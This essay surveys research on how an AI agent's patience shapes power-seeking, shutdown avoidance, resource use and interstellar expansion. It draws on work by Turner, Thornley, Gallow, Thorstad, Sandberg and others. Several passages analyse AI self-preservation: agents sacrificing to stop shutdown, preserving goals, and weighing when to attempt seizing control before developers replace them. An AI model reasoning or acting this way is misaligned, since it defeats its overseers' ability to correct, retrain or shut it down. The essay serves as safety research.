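Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, worked out which actions gain the most POWER at the two extremes of the discount factor γ. For γ = 0, he assumed that rewards are independent draws from the same distribution and that actions have deterministic outcomes, both in the agent's current state and in the states it could enter next (local determinism). Under these assumptions, the most power-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors, regardless of what lies beyond them. For example, a state with three dead-end successors offers more POWER than a state with one successor, even if that one leads to a billion other states.

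An agent with γ = 0 would not seek this kind of power. It maximizes only the reward in the next state, and when rewards are drawn independently, a state with many successors is no more likely than any other to have a high reward. Seeking power therefore doesn't make an action more likely to be optimal.

Turner proved that when γ = 1, any action that keeps the agent where it is is maximally power-seeking. Anything the agent could reach by moving now, it could also reach by staying first and moving later, and without discounting, the delay doesn't make later rewards less valuable. If the agent has such an action, no action can be expected to increase its POWER, though many can reduce it. A perfectly patient agent therefore has reason to avoid closing off options, but no reason of this kind to hurry to gain new ones.

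An agent in the real universe may never have such an action. While it waits, stars burn their fuel, rivals may claim territory, and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Even if it stays where it is for a million years, it will end up in a different state with fewer successors. If a perfectly patient agent hurries, it does so because of such losses, not because of its discount factor.

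Turner also points out that an agent may gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next, much as people earn money to spend it. An agent that gathers fuel for a billion years and then burns it all to produce one result would be gaining POWER and then giving it up in this way.

### A short path and a long path

A numerical example shows the effect of discounting between these extremes. Suppose an agent can take a short path that leads to 2 end states, or a path n steps longer that leads to 5 others. It receives no reward on the way, and each end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

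The best of k such draws averages k/(k+1), so the best reward averages 2/3 on the short path and 5/6 on the long one. The n extra steps multiply the value of the long path by γⁿ, so it has the higher average value only if γⁿ is greater than (2/3)/(5/6), or 0.8. For one extra step, γ must be above 0.8. For ten, it must be above about 0.978, and for a million, above about 0.9999998.

The share of goals for which the long path is optimal follows a different formula. Let A be the best reward on the long path. The long path is optimal if both rewards on the short path are below γⁿA, which has probability γ²ⁿA². Since A² averages 5/7, the long path is optimal for (5/7)γ²ⁿ of all goals. This share approaches 5/7 as γ approaches 1, because each of the seven end states is equally likely to be the best.

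| Weight left after the extra steps (γⁿ) | Average value of long path ÷ short path | Goals for which the long path is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 1.125 | 58% |
| 0.82 | 1.025 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.7% |

When γⁿ is between 0.8 and about 0.837, the long path has the higher average value but the short path is optimal for most goals. This happens because the long path's advantage under the goals that favour it is larger, on average, than its disadvantage under the others. Predicting the agent's choice from average value alone would therefore be wrong for most goals.

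The example also shows that extra options may add little value. The long path's average best reward can't exceed 1, however many end states it leads to, so the long path can be worth at most 1.5 times as much as the short one. For a detour of a million years, the break-even discount rate is therefore at most 0.4 in a million a year, compared with 7 in a million for a thousandfold gain.

This ceiling assumes that rewards are spread evenly. Suppose an end state either satisfies the goal completely or is worthless, and only one in a million satisfies it. An agent that can reach two end states then has a two-in-a-million chance of success, while one that can reach a million has a 63% chance. The long path is worth about 316,000 times as much, and the break-even rate for a million-year detour rises to about 13 in a million a year. Goals that very few outcomes satisfy can therefore justify much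 longer detours than goals that most outcomes satisfy, which can justify hardly any.

### Patience and the off switch

A patient agent has more to lose if someone switches it off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of the paper's three theorems shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the button is pressed.

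The theorem has five premises:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It is indifferent between two histories if it achieves its goals equally well at every step in both and the button is pressed at the same time.
- It can compare any two options, so it always prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
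- It is patient in the case at hand, meaning that it would accept a given loss now for a given gain later.

Take a future in which the agent keeps running, and suppose the agent prefers it to shutting down. Because the agent is patient, it would accept a loss now to get some better future instead of this one. By transitivity, it prefers the loss followed by the better future to no loss followed by shutdown, so it will accept a loss to keep the button unpressed. If it prefers shutdown to the original future, similar reasoning shows that it will accept a loss to have the button pressed rather than face a somewhat worse future. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

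Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step without discoveries. It would then give up 50 facts at the first step to run for one more step and discover 101. A discount factor of 0.5 is enough to produce this preference, and an agent much less patient than that would be of little use for anything that takes planning.

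The sacrifice an agent would make to avoid shutdown grows quickly with γ. An agent that values output linearly and produces one unit per step forever would give up as much as γ/(1−γ) units now to avoid permanent shutdown at the next step. That is 9 units when γ is 0.9, 99 when it is 0.99, and about a million when it is 0.999999. At a discount rate of one in a billion a year, the agent would give up a billion years' worth of output. An agent that faces other dangers would give up less, because it might not survive to use the extra time.

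In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to another of Thornley's theorems, which shows that agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about people's preferences might want to stop once someone asks.

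Thornley answers that nobody knows how to train an aversion to tampering that is both general and strong enough. A powerful agent might find a way to tamper that its training never covered, and a patient agent would give up a good deal to look for one. Thorstad's objection is convincing for an agent that already cares about people. Patience may even give such an agent a reason to obey, because a patient agent that cares about people gives more weight to the lasting harm described in the request, while an agent with a random goal has no such reason.

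One can also drop the premise that the agent can compare any two options. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well however long it runs, but has no preference for running longer. Thorstad objects that it performs badly whenever more time would help. In a small grid world where pressing a button extends the game, an ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while an agent trained this way chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the extra time would bring. By the same reasoning, it would give up nothing to make sure that it outlived a million-year project.

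### From useful to pursued

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires but reaches much weaker conclusions than Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a random value to every way the world might turn out. He proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. He then asks which acts Sia is more likely to choose than chance alone would suggest, and finds three biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, better thinking, new technology or resources.

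In the two-path example, the bias toward later choices favors the long path, as Turner and colleagues' theorem does at γ = 1, because that path leads to more places. But Gallow's agent, Sia, has no discount factor. If she assigns an independent random value to each of the seven complete histories, the long path is best for 5 in 7 of her possible desires even if it takes a trillion years, because she is as likely to love a long wait as to hate it. A discount factor is therefore a substantial assumption about what the agent wants. Tarsney similarly criticizes the earlier theorems for assuming that an agent adds up a separate, discounted reward for each moment.

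Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at far lower cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about its desires. Likewise, if a plan ties up a star for a million years, whether the lost output is a high cost depends on whether the agent wanted it.

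Tarsney replies that arguments like Gallow's show that the claim of convergent power-seeking lacks support, not that it is false. He models an agent's final goal as a random assignment of value to outcomes that favours no outcome in advance, and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most such goals.

Tarsney found that power alone can't always rank an agent's options, and a change to the two-path example illustrates why. Suppose again that each end state either satisfies the goal or is worthless. If each has a 1% chance of satisfying it, the long path has the higher average value whenever γⁿ is above about 0.41. If each has a 90% chance, γⁿ must be above 0.99. Each path has the same number of end states in both cases, so counting options isn't enough to determine which path to expect.

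Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power makes sense because an agent that could bring about any outcome could also bring about every outcome available from a less powerful position. The exception is weaker if power comes late. A long path with an unlimited number of end states would offer close to absolute power, but if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the short path still has the higher average value when γⁿ is below 2/3.

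Thorstad adds that the case for catastrophe must show that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, not just that they would pursue it. He thinks the existing arguments don't establish this.

Part of this objection does not apply to Turner and colleagues' results. An optimal policy already accounts for the whole reward function, including any reward for leaving other agents alone, so an optimal agent will follow it. But real systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Turner's later work extends the tendency to many other decision-making procedures, so the assumption of perfect optimality matters less.

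A larger difficulty is that people don't choose an AI system's goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) on this point. The theorem concerns an agent in a situation that wasn't in its training. It shows that, for γ close enough to 1, a goal that favours shutdown stops favouring it if the reward for the shutdown state is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramár then treat all goals that fit the training equally well as equally likely, so shutdown becomes improbable when the agent has many states it can keep returning to.

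Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because it is new. Trained systems generalise in a similar way. His argument makes it hard to read the theorems' percentages as forecasts about systems people have trained. The percentages describe what to expect when nothing is known about the goal, which may be closer to our situation with an agent in another galaxy.

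### Keeping a goal for a million years

To finish a million-year project, an agent has to keep its goal that long, and Bostrom would expect it to try. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so abandoning it is not a failure to take a necessary means to any goal the agent has. The agent may have had bad reasons for the change, but that would be a fault in how it chooses its ends, not its means.

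Gallow, by contrast, finds that even when Sia's desires are random, she is biased toward keeping them, because she judges the future by the desires she has when she chooses. Sometimes, though, changing her desires could be the best way to satisfy her current ones. For example, she might want to press the left-hand button as often as possible, and a button on the right might give her a lasting desire to do exactly that.

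The timing problem seems strongest when a goal changes all at once, with no earlier decision that allowed it. An agent with a very long plan has many chances to act before its goal changes. If it expects the goal to drift over the next thousand years, it can store a copy now, or build machinery that will finish the project even if the goal changes. It takes these precautions while it still has the goal, so they are ordinary means of achieving it. Any remaining chance of drift adds to the hazard rate. An agent with a horizon of a century has far less reason to take such precautions, because it barely cares what its successors will do after that.

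### Would a short-term maximiser be safe?

If patience makes agents seek power and resist shutdown, a very impatient agent might do neither. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or stockpiling resources would delay the delivery.

People who work on AI safety disagree about how far this goes. Some argue that a paperclip maker that would always take one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute's time would be essentially exempt from instrumental convergence, because it would never sacrifice reward now for reward later. Opponents accept that such an agent could exist but consider it very unnatural. They argue that long-term thinking is useful for so many tasks that most programs capable of it would also come to care about the long term. If so, building a capable agent that cares only about the next minute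 is at least as hard as building one with no convergent goals at all. The usual reply is that an agent can think about the distant future without caring about it, and that a short-term goal is as compatible with high intelligence as any other.

The two sides disagree partly about which agents training would produce, which is an empirical question. But even if someone built the short-term paperclip maker, its impatience would rule out only slow plans. Preferring one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute means a discount factor below 0.01 per minute, so the agent would never take a detour of even a few minutes to gain more options. But a factor of exactly 0.01 per minute is about 0.93 per second, so an agent with that factor would give up about 12 seconds' worth of paperclips to avoid permanent shutdown one second from now.

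Impatience can also make an agent's methods more drastic. Thorstad quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test all its drugs at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad doubts that a modern system would interpret the request so crudely, and reports that the language model GPT-4o rejected the idea when he suggested it. But if a system did have that goal, a shorter horizon would give it less reason to choose slower, ordinary clinical trials.

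## Economic models: how fast to use a finite stock, alone and among rivals

The break-even rule assumes that an agent either uses its whole stock at once or puts it all into a single project. An agent with a star's worth of fuel can also use a little each year. Economists' standard model for deciding how much is called the cake-eating problem, because the stock only shrinks, like a cake being eaten.

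### A lone owner

In the version in QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, an owner starts with a cake of known size, eats some in each period and keeps the rest. Discounting gives the owner a reason to eat early, but each extra slice in the same period adds less utility than the one before, so there is also a reason to spread the eating out.

Suppose using c units in a year is worth ln c, so one more unit is worth 1/c. Moving a small amount from this year to next year loses 1/c per unit and gains γ/c′, where c′ is next year's use. Under the best plan no such move helps, so c′ = γc. The lecture notes *Constrained Optimization* derive the same relation. The yearly amounts c, γc, γ²c and so on add up to c/(1−γ), which must equal the whole stock, so the owner uses a share 1−γ of what remains each year. When the discount rate ρ is small, this share is almost exactly ρ.

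An owner with a discount rate of 1% a year therefore burns 1% of its remaining fuel each year, so its stock and its discount weights halve in the same time.

QuantEcon solves the problem for a family of goals that differ in how quickly extra output loses value, a speed written as η. The owner uses roughly ρ/η of the remaining stock each year, as long as ρ/η is small. The logarithmic goal has η = 1. When η is close to 0, the goal is almost linear, and an owner with any fixed positive discount rate uses nearly everything at once. When η is above 1, the goal is bounded and the stock lasts longer than it does under the logarithmic goal.

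If a lone owner doesn't discount and the future is endless, every plan for using a finite stock can be improved on. *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2015) cites a proof of this by the economist David Gale. Suppose a year's value is the square root of the amount used. Spreading 100 units evenly over 100 years is then worth 100, and spreading them over 400 years is worth 200. Adding more years always raises the total, but spreading the stock evenly over endless years would mean using nothing each year, which is worth nothing. The owner in the paradox of the postponed splurge was waiting for a return, but here there is no best plan even though the stock earns no return.

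If a perfectly patient agent with this goal must also burn k units each year it runs, its best plan for a stock of X units lasts X/(2k) years. With a billion units of fuel and an upkeep of one unit a year, it would run for 500 million years and then stop. Half the fuel would go to upkeep and half to the thing it wants.

### When energy becomes more useful

In 1931, the economist Harold Hotelling asked how fast the owner of a mine should dig. Under his rule, the net price of the resource (its price minus the cost of extracting it) rises at the rate of interest. If the net price rose more slowly, owners would earn more by digging now and investing the money. If it rose faster, they would leave the ore in the ground, and the shortage would push up today's price.

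An agent alone with its star has no market price to watch, but it can ask the same question about how much a unit of energy does for its goal. Suppose better technology or a colder universe makes each unit more useful by a fraction g each year. An agent with a linear goal still follows the earlier rule for how long to wait, keeping everything while g is above ρ and then spending it all. With other goals, the agent uses a share g + (ρ−g)/η of its remaining stock each year. The table applies this to an agent with a discount rate of 0.1% a year.

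| Goal | Usefulness constant | Rising 0.05% a year | Rising 0.15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | uses everything at once | uses everything at once | uses nothing yet |
| η = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Bounded (η = 2) | 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.125% |

The improvement doesn't change how fast the logarithmic agent uses energy. The logarithm of usefulness times energy is the sum of their logarithms, so a change in usefulness adds the same amount to the value of every plan. The bounded agent uses more energy now when it expects improvement, because its later years will be well supplied anyway.

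The argument for sleeping until the universe is colder therefore needs both a nearly linear goal and a very low discount rate. A logarithmic agent with a discount rate of one in a trillion would still have about a quarter of its fuel after 1.4 trillion years, and could then use it very efficiently. But it would have saved just as much if the universe had stayed warm, because it was saving to spread out its use of the fuel.

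### Machines that copy themselves

Unlike a stock of fuel, factories can be used to build more factories. In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save when its savings earn a return. In the modern form of the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (r−ρ)/η a year, where r is the return on capital. For an AI system, consumption is whatever it spends on its final goal instead of reinvesting.

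If machines can double their number every year, r is about 69% a year. While the doubling lasts, consumption grows by 68% a year for a logarithmic agent with a discount rate of 1%, and by 69% for a perfectly patient one. Both agents consume very little at first, because ten years of doubling turns one machine into about a thousand. Forty doublings turn one tonne of machinery into about a trillion tonnes.

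The two agents start to behave differently only when copying slows, because there is too little material or new material is too far away, and the return falls toward 1%. An observer would therefore learn almost nothing about an AI system's discount rate from watching it expand rapidly in its first few decades.

Patience affects when an agent should start a project. Without rivals, delaying it for a century of testing reduces its present value by about 63% for an agent with a discount rate of 1% a year, but by only a ten-millionth for an agent with a rate of one in a billion.

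### What speed is worth

An agent that doesn't discount can still benefit from speed. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* lists several ways speed is useful. A faster process produces more in a given interval. It can also make events happen in a better order. Japan's earthquake warning system is useful because it stops trains before the shaking arrives, and a warning one minute later would be useless. Speed can also give control over timing. Bomb disposal teams begin by vibrating the device, so that if it is going to explode, it explodes when they choose.

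When the discount rate is zero, the remaining reason to act quickly is that the order of events can matter. Sandberg reports Bostrom's argument that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the answer earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. If the answer would have come a century later anyway, the discoverer has brought it forward by a century. That matters a lot to a person but very little to an agent with a billion-year horizon, unless something irreversible would have happened in the meantime.

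An agent in a hurry can even finish sooner by waiting before it starts. Sandberg cites a 1999 analysis of long computations on machines that keep getting faster. If computers double in speed every two years, and a calculation would take 100 years on today's machine, the quickest way to get the answer is to wait about ten years and then run the calculation for about three.

Speed is more valuable when there are rivals. Normally it is rational to go faster only until the extra cost equals the extra gain. Sandberg argues that when the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, it is rational to go beyond that point, at least for long enough to push slower competitors out. In high-frequency trading, a one-millisecond lead is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more by some estimates.

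### Patient owners and secure property

Ramsey conjectured that if several agents owned separate stocks and could all invest at the same return, the most patient would end up owning all the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980.

Under the Ramsey rule, an agent with logarithmic utility and discount rate ρ consumes a share ρ of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows at r−ρ, where r is the return on capital. If two such agents start with equal wealth and have discount rates of 1% and 0.1%, the second is about 8,000 times as rich as the first after 1,000 years. As capital accumulates, its return falls. In Becker's model, the return settles at the lowest discount rate in the population, and everyone with a higher rate spends down their wealth until they live on wages alone.

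All of this can happen through voluntary trade. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a star that becomes useful in 10,000 years is worth practically nothing today, so its owner would trade it for a little energy now, and a more patient agent would gladly accept. The same process works between agents that are both extraordinarily patient by human standards. If one has a discount rate of one in a million a year and the other one in a billion, the more patient agent is about 22,000 times as rich as the other after ten million years.

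If this result carried over to AI systems, agents willing to undertake slow, costly plans would eventually own most resources, even if such agents were rare at the start. But the households in Becker's model all earn the same return, never change their discount rates, and cannot borrow against future wages. Most importantly, they never take each other's savings. A patient agent with a large unspent stock is an attractive target for theft, and there may be no court to protect it.

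Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a reason to think owners could manage without one. An owner that can convert matter into energy can threaten to dissipate everything it has before an invader gets it. The invader would then have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing. The threat fails against an invader that wants something else, such as the owner's destruction, and it protects only resources that someone already holds.

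### Sharing one stock

When several agents draw on the same stock, patience can become a disadvantage. Mitra and Sorger studied a game in which each player takes some of a shared, non-renewable resource every period. They looked for equilibria in which each player takes a fixed share of what is left and none would gain by changing strategy.

A player that leaves a unit in the ground benefits only from the part that the others don't take. If they take 38% of whatever remains, 0.62 of the unit is left by the next period, so the player treats the future much as it would with an additional discount factor of 0.62. Because of this effect, two perfectly patient players can each have a best plan, even though a perfectly patient lone owner has none.

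However, the plans use up the stock quickly. With two identical players, no discounting and η = 1/3, each player takes 38% of the remaining stock in every period, for a total of 76%. A third player raises the total to 95%.

If the players differ in patience and η = 1/2, a player whose discount factor is 0.5 takes 62% of the remaining stock each period, while a perfectly patient one takes 24%. The impatient player gets about 72% of the resource over the whole game. This reverses Becker's result, and the main difference is that players here don't own what they leave behind. Mitra and Sorger also show that making either player more patient slows the depletion, though it doesn't help that player.

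These percentages depend on how often the players can take from the stock, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Mitra and Sorger also point out that an earlier model in continuous time had equilibria under quite different conditions. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, because it requires only that rivals take more when the stock is larger.

### Racing for unclaimed stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread among unclaimed stars and keep whichever they reach first. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes, choosing how fast they fly, how far they go and how much protection they carry. Colonists differ in what they value, but Hanson concluded that after many generations those at the frontier would be the ones that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever else they might have wanted to do with a star.

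At that speed, on average only one of all the probes that a colony launches survives to settle another star. If more survived, the colony could sacrifice some of them to go faster. Better protection greatly reduces the number of probes needed. When the danger per light-year is constant, halving it reduces that number to its square root. A colony that would otherwise launch a trillion probes to get one through could launch a million tougher ones, and put a million times the resources into each.

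Hanson found that once the expansion has settled into a steady wave, these colonists are infinitely patient with investments whose returns keep up with the frontier but discount returns that fall behind it, so no ordinary discount rate describes them. They wait to launch until growth at home slows down. They don't stay to collect most of a star's light or extract much of its mass, because Hanson assumes that such projects take too long to yield a return.

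Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Such a race would use up whatever supports rapid growth, leave the rest, and take the frontier away from anyone who wanted to stop and work on a slow project. Hanson suggests that more patient colonists might come later for what remains, but does not model this in detail. A second wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would cover about half the volume.

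In *Space races*, Sandberg replies that the race need not have many generations. Hanson's probes make short hops between stars, so selection can act many times. Sandberg and a colleague had argued earlier that a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. The probes would then settle the stars of each galaxy, with few rounds of copying between the first launch and the last.

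He also calculates that high speed takes few resources compared with what it gains. A group that turns half its mass into probes and half into launch energy can send them at 87% of the speed of light. Putting nine tenths into energy raises the speed to 99.5% but leaves a fifth as many probes. Beyond this point, enormous amounts of energy add very little speed.

Sandberg measures the effort by an energy factor, a moving probe's total energy divided by its energy at rest. At 87% of the speed of light, the factor is 2. He also considers an extreme factor of 100 million, around which collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang begin to create new particles. The radius of the region that the group must harvest for fuel grows only as the cube root of the energy, so it is 464 times larger than at a factor of 2. One solar system can power a launch at the lower speed, so the extreme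 launch would take about 100 million solar systems. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that a race would burn most of the universe as fuel, but it has exceptions. Sandberg accepts that using vast resources on probes can be rational if the route is so dangerous that a huge number must be sent for one to get through. It can also be rational when all rivals have reached the top speed and each extra probe adds another chance of arriving first. If probes could collect material and copy themselves in flight, there would be many generations again. That would be hard near the speed of light, because a probe must accelerate everything it collects to its own speed.

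A long race would not necessarily eliminate patient agents. A patient agent can fly exactly as its rivals do until no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach, and only then turn to its own goal. The instructions for doing so would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The expansion of space limits how far the race can go, so this lag could not keep growing until it mattered, as it eventually would in a race without limit. The plan requires every probe to keep its goal through all the copying, which error-correcting codes make much easier for software than for living things.

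Sandberg thinks settling space could still do harm. Groups too far apart to coordinate could fight, or use their energy early because they don't trust each other to wait, and so lose the enormous gain he expects from aestivation. Launching the probes uses little energy compared with what the groups could waste afterwards.

### An AI that expects to be replaced

If an AI system's developers train a new version every year or so, its rival may be the next version rather than another civilisation.

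Suppose a system has no pure time preference and wants something in the outside world. Each year there is an even chance that its developers will replace it with a system that has other goals, or retrain it until its own goals change. If its plans succeed only while it is there to carry them out, it discounts for replacement as it would for any other hazard, and gives a benefit ten years away about a thousandth of the weight of the same benefit now. It would look extremely impatient to an observer, because it would rather have one unit now than a thousand in ten years.

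The same arithmetic applies to attempts to gain control. Say the system could try now with a 10% chance of success, or prepare for five years and have a 60% chance. If it were safe from replacement, it would prepare. If it had a 50% chance of being replaced each year, preparing would give it only about a 2% chance of success, so trying now would be better. But it may prefer to do neither if it gets much of what it wants by cooperating and would lose that if the attempt failed.

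This produces haste only if the system cares about what happens after it is replaced and its successor has different goals. A system that cares only about its current task has nothing to protect after replacement, and a successor with the same goals would finish the old system's projects. Developers could reduce the pressure to hurry by storing old systems and credibly promising to run them again, because replacement would then be temporary.

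In his paper on speed, Sandberg notes that, more generally, rapid change usually brings more uncertainty and faster discounting, and that changes in technology, funding and risk make long projects such as settling other planets less likely to be completed. A period of rapid AI progress could therefore make both people and AI agents more short-sighted.

This kind of haste would end once nobody could replace the system. Its behaviour while developers can still test it might therefore be a poor guide to how it would use the resources of a galaxy.

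### One agent or many

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that how our descendants treat their surroundings will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but at larger scales they compete for scarce resources. If our descendants compete in the same way, selection will favour some strategies over others, but coordination may let them choose their strategies.

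A singleton is the extreme case of coordination, and the lone-owner models apply to it directly. It loses nothing to rivals by waiting. It may still have reason to hurry, because stars burn their fuel and distant galaxies recede, but it can weigh those losses against the drawbacks of moving faster.

Competing agents have a strong reason to claim resources early, but that isn't in itself a reason to use them early. Suppose energy will be a thousand times more useful in the distant future, and two agents with linear goals and no discounting reach a new galaxy at about the same time. Each wants to claim as much of it as possible immediately. Each then does better to leave its share unused if its chance of keeping it until then is above one in a thousand. If energy will be only twice as useful, the chance must be above one half. A race could therefore produce very fast expansion followed by a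 very long wait, provided claims are reasonably secure.

A singleton spread over many stars would have trouble controlling its own colonies. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a colony on the far side could start burning its reserves tens of thousands of years before the centre knew about it, and any response would take just as long to arrive. If the singleton wants its colonies to save their reserves, it has to build that restraint into the probes before it launches them.

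## Physical calculations: whether to expand at once or wait and travel faster

A singleton that has settled what its probes should do still has to decide when to launch them. Each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, but a later launch may be safer or allow faster travel. Based on the physical figures, a patient agent with no rivals would gain far more by waiting than it would lose.

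### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom set out the case for expanding without delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Even with only ten billion biological people around each star, delay loses tens of trillions of potential lives every second.

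Bostrom nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as many good lives as possible, should prioritize safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years would lose only a small fraction of what they could yield. He estimated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. (According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean an expansion that fails rather than one that starts late.) The same arithmetic applies to an AI with a linear goal and no time preference, whether it counts lives or paperclips.

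The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the relative loss is what matters, and that it is small. He gives the calculation in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Light that leaves Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Anything farther away recedes too quickly, because the expansion of space is accelerating. This limit shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the reachable volume lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in five billion. That is roughly three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion.

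| Delay before launch | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 or so in the Local Group, which gravity holds together |

These shares are much the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They leave out the starlight that shines into empty space in the meantime, but Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, so the lost starlight would matter little to an agent that could do this and more to one limited to solar collectors.

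In the break-even rule, the receding galaxies act like a hazard rate of about 0.2 in a billion per year, far smaller than most other hazards. If staying in one solar system adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of destruction, that danger causes about 5,000 times as much expected loss per year of waiting as the receding galaxies do. Bostrom's conclusion therefore supports delay only if the delay makes the agent safer. Since spreading out makes an agent harder to destroy, a cautious agent might settle a few neighbouring systems early and postpone the main launch.

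### Launching to every reachable galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a self-copying probe to every reachable galaxy. They assumed people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it builds a tree that makes more acorns, so they allowed 30 grams for a machine that could land on an asteroid and build what it needs. Their upper bound for the machine's mass was 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design.

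The energy comes from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Machines build the swarm out of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. Even if a batch takes five years to process and put in orbit, the machines use up the planet in 31 years. Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes, so they carry fuel only for stopping.

The need to stop limits the probes' speed. To brake a 30-gram payload from 80% of the speed of light, a fusion-powered probe has to weigh about 14 tonnes at launch. To brake it from 99%, the probe would have to weigh more than a billion tonnes. Antimatter would cut that to a few kilograms.

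| Launch speed | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Time to collect the launch energy | Greatest distance | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | fission | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 1.24 gigaparsecs | 116 million |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 2.33 gigaparsecs | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 2.3 hours | 4.09 gigaparsecs | 4.1 billion |

A gigaparsec is about 3.26 billion light-years. The fusion launch takes the most energy, about 1.4×10³⁰ joules. The times are for a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and guns that waste half of that power. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe. They counted only bright galaxies, which partly explains why Ord's total is higher.

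The paper describes its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common, travel beyond the Local Group would become problematic. The time needed to collect the energy also depends on the payload. With the 500-tonne machine, it would be between 938 and 11,400 years in the three cases above. That is still very short on a cosmic scale, but an agent with a discount rate of 1% a year would not start.

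### Waiting for a faster probe

Armstrong concluded that a civilisation should take its time over research and then travel as fast as it can. Going from 80% to 99% of light speed multiplies the matter within reach by about 5.4, while launching a million years later reduces it by 0.02%. By his reckoning, even a million-year wait for an extra 0.1% of speed is worthwhile, because a probe's speed advantage builds up over a journey of billions of years. A probe that holds a constant speed reaches a distance proportional to that speed, and the matter within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so 0.1% more speed adds about 0.3% more matter, or 15 times what the delay loses.

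Increasing travel speed from 80% to 99% of the speed of light would justify a far longer wait. By Ord's figures, a perfectly patient and safe agent would break even after waiting about nine billion years.

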